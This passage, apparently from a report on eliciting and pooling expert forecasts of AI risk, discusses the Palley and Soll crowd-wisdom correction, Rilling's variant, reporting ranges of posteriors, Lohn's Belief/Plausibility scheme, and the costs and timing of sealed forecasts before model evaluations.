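In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll correct for shared information without requiring experts to separate it from what they know privately. Each expert gives an estimate and also guesses the average estimate of the rest of the panel. Experts who have only the shared information expect that average to match their own estimate. Those with private information expect it to be closer to the shared view than their own estimate is. The average estimate therefore differs from the average guess in the direction of the private information.

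Suppose a large panel estimates what share of attacks would succeed with a model's help. The true share is 50%, but a published benchmark result suggests 30%. Half of the panel also have private information and give it a weight of 0.4. In the model that Rilling uses, the panel's average estimate is 34%, and its average guess of the others' mean estimate is 30.8%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, minimal pivoting, adds the gap to the average once, which gives 37.2%. Rilling adds it twice, which gives 40.4%. He proves that, for a very large panel that fits the model, two is the largest fixed multiple of the gap for which the corrected estimate never has a greater expected squared error than the plain average.

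Someone who knew how many panel members had private information, and how much weight those members gave it, could calculate that the gap should be added five times, which gives exactly 50%. But an analyst who thought only a quarter of the panel had private information would add it ten times and get 66%. The methods in Rilling and in Palley and Soll produce a smaller improvement but don't require such a guess.

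Rilling tested his version on twelve datasets in which people estimated calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins, predicted basketball games and answered trivia questions. It beat the average in all twelve, by about 9% for calories but by under 1% for one of the basketball sets.

These groups had between 46 and 165 members, and most AI panels are much smaller. If nine experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of 5 points. Adding the gap twice means tripling the average estimate and subtracting twice the average guess, which could raise the standard error to as much as 15 points if the guesses hardly vary. The expected improvement in the example above was only 6.4 points. Palley and Soll also found that minimal pivoting worked less well for coins that nearly always landed on the same side, and probabilities of catastrophe are usually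 close to zero. An organiser who still wants to try the method should ask both questions before any discussion, because after a Delphi round everyone knows what the others think and the gap largely disappears.

### Reporting a range

When a correction depends on unknown numbers, an analyst can repeat the calculation with different values and publish all the results. *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* (2010) illustrates this with a theorist who, when pressed, sketches a rough curve for a prior. The analyst then tries wider, narrower and differently shaped curves to see how much the conclusion changes. Each result shows what someone who started with a particular prior should believe after seeing the data.

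For an AI panel, the prior might be anywhere from 5% to 15% and the likelihood ratio anywhere from 3 to 8, which gives a posterior between 14% and 59%. If a developer has committed to stronger safeguards once the probability reaches 10%, this range is precise enough, because all of it is above 10%. If the threshold is 30%, the developer needs more evidence, which a single figure of 40% would have hidden.

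A range can also describe how much an expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests replacing a single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. One expert's 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and another's for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both experts find the evidence against the event three times as strong as the evidence for it, but the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn calls the certainty in favour "Belief", and the sum of that certainty and the ignorance "Plausibility". Both are 25% for the first expert, but they are 0.1% and 99.7% for the second. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

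These questions would distinguish an expert who has read one benchmark report from one who has studied cybercrime for a decade, even if both say 25%. But they don't prevent double counting. If two independent witnesses are each 80% reliable and accuse the same person, the Belief in that person's guilt is 96%, because there is a 4% chance that both are unreliable. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the Belief is still 80%. An analyst who combines two experts' judgments has to know which case applies, whether the experts report probabilities or Belief.

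### What the remedies cost

Experts can record a forecast before they see a benchmark result and update it afterwards. Recording the first forecast takes an hour or so, and the organiser can still use the updated one for the decision. This addresses the objection that an expert who hasn't seen the best evidence may give a worse forecast. Forensic examiners have long made the same objection to restrictions on what they may know. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a different reply by William Thompson, one of Krane's co-authors, who modelled how examiners' decisions affect verdicts. If irrelevant details lead examiners to accept weaker matches, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. That reply is of little help here because a benchmark result is relevant to the forecast.

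Sealed forecasts also go out of date. A probability recorded in March for "the next model" may be of little use in September if the developer has since changed its training methods and released two other models. The organiser can collect the forecasts a few days before the tests start, when the experts know everything except the results. This timing is hardest inside a company, where staff see early versions of a model and the first results may arrive within hours. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra followed only a few days of internal tests. A forecast would have had to be on file before those tests began. If it was a month old by then, the expert could add a dated revision with reasons and leave the original in place.

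The most serious objection is that corrections rest on guesses, and it has no general answer. The 94% above depends on an invented correlation, and the 2% on a mistaken guess about the public odds. Estimates like these may be worse than the uncorrected average because they make the problem look solved. An analyst should at least publish the original answers, the assumed values and the results under other assumptions. If reasonable assumptions lead to opposite decisions, the remaining effort would be better spent on a new test that the experts haven't seen.

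### Matching the remedy to the judgement

Sealing a score forecast before the result exists is enough to keep it independent of that result. If the organiser wants to combine forecasts from many people who have all studied the same earlier scores, Palley and Soll's method is worth trying, because the organiser can soon check against the real score whether it helped.

Experts should make conditional forecasts before any model has met the condition. If a model already has, the organiser can ask what the experts have read about it and label the published forecasts as informed. Formulas for pooling forecasts need special care because they can count shared reasoning as independent evidence. In SaferAI's pilot, seven experts were given a baseline of 25% and gave an average of 28% for the easiest task. They had all raised the estimate for the same reason, which was the task in front of them. If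 an analyst counted the baseline once as public information and treated each small increase as private evidence, the pooled forecast would be about 50%, far above any expert's forecast.

The remedy for a threshold judgement depends on how people will use it. A developer's final verdict already reflects the scores and needs no correction. A regulator that wants to weigh a judgement alongside the scores needs either a prior and likelihood ratios recorded before the tests, or an assessor who examines the model without knowing its scores. Dividing out a test's result is a last resort, for when the test turns out to be faulty after the verdict took it into account.
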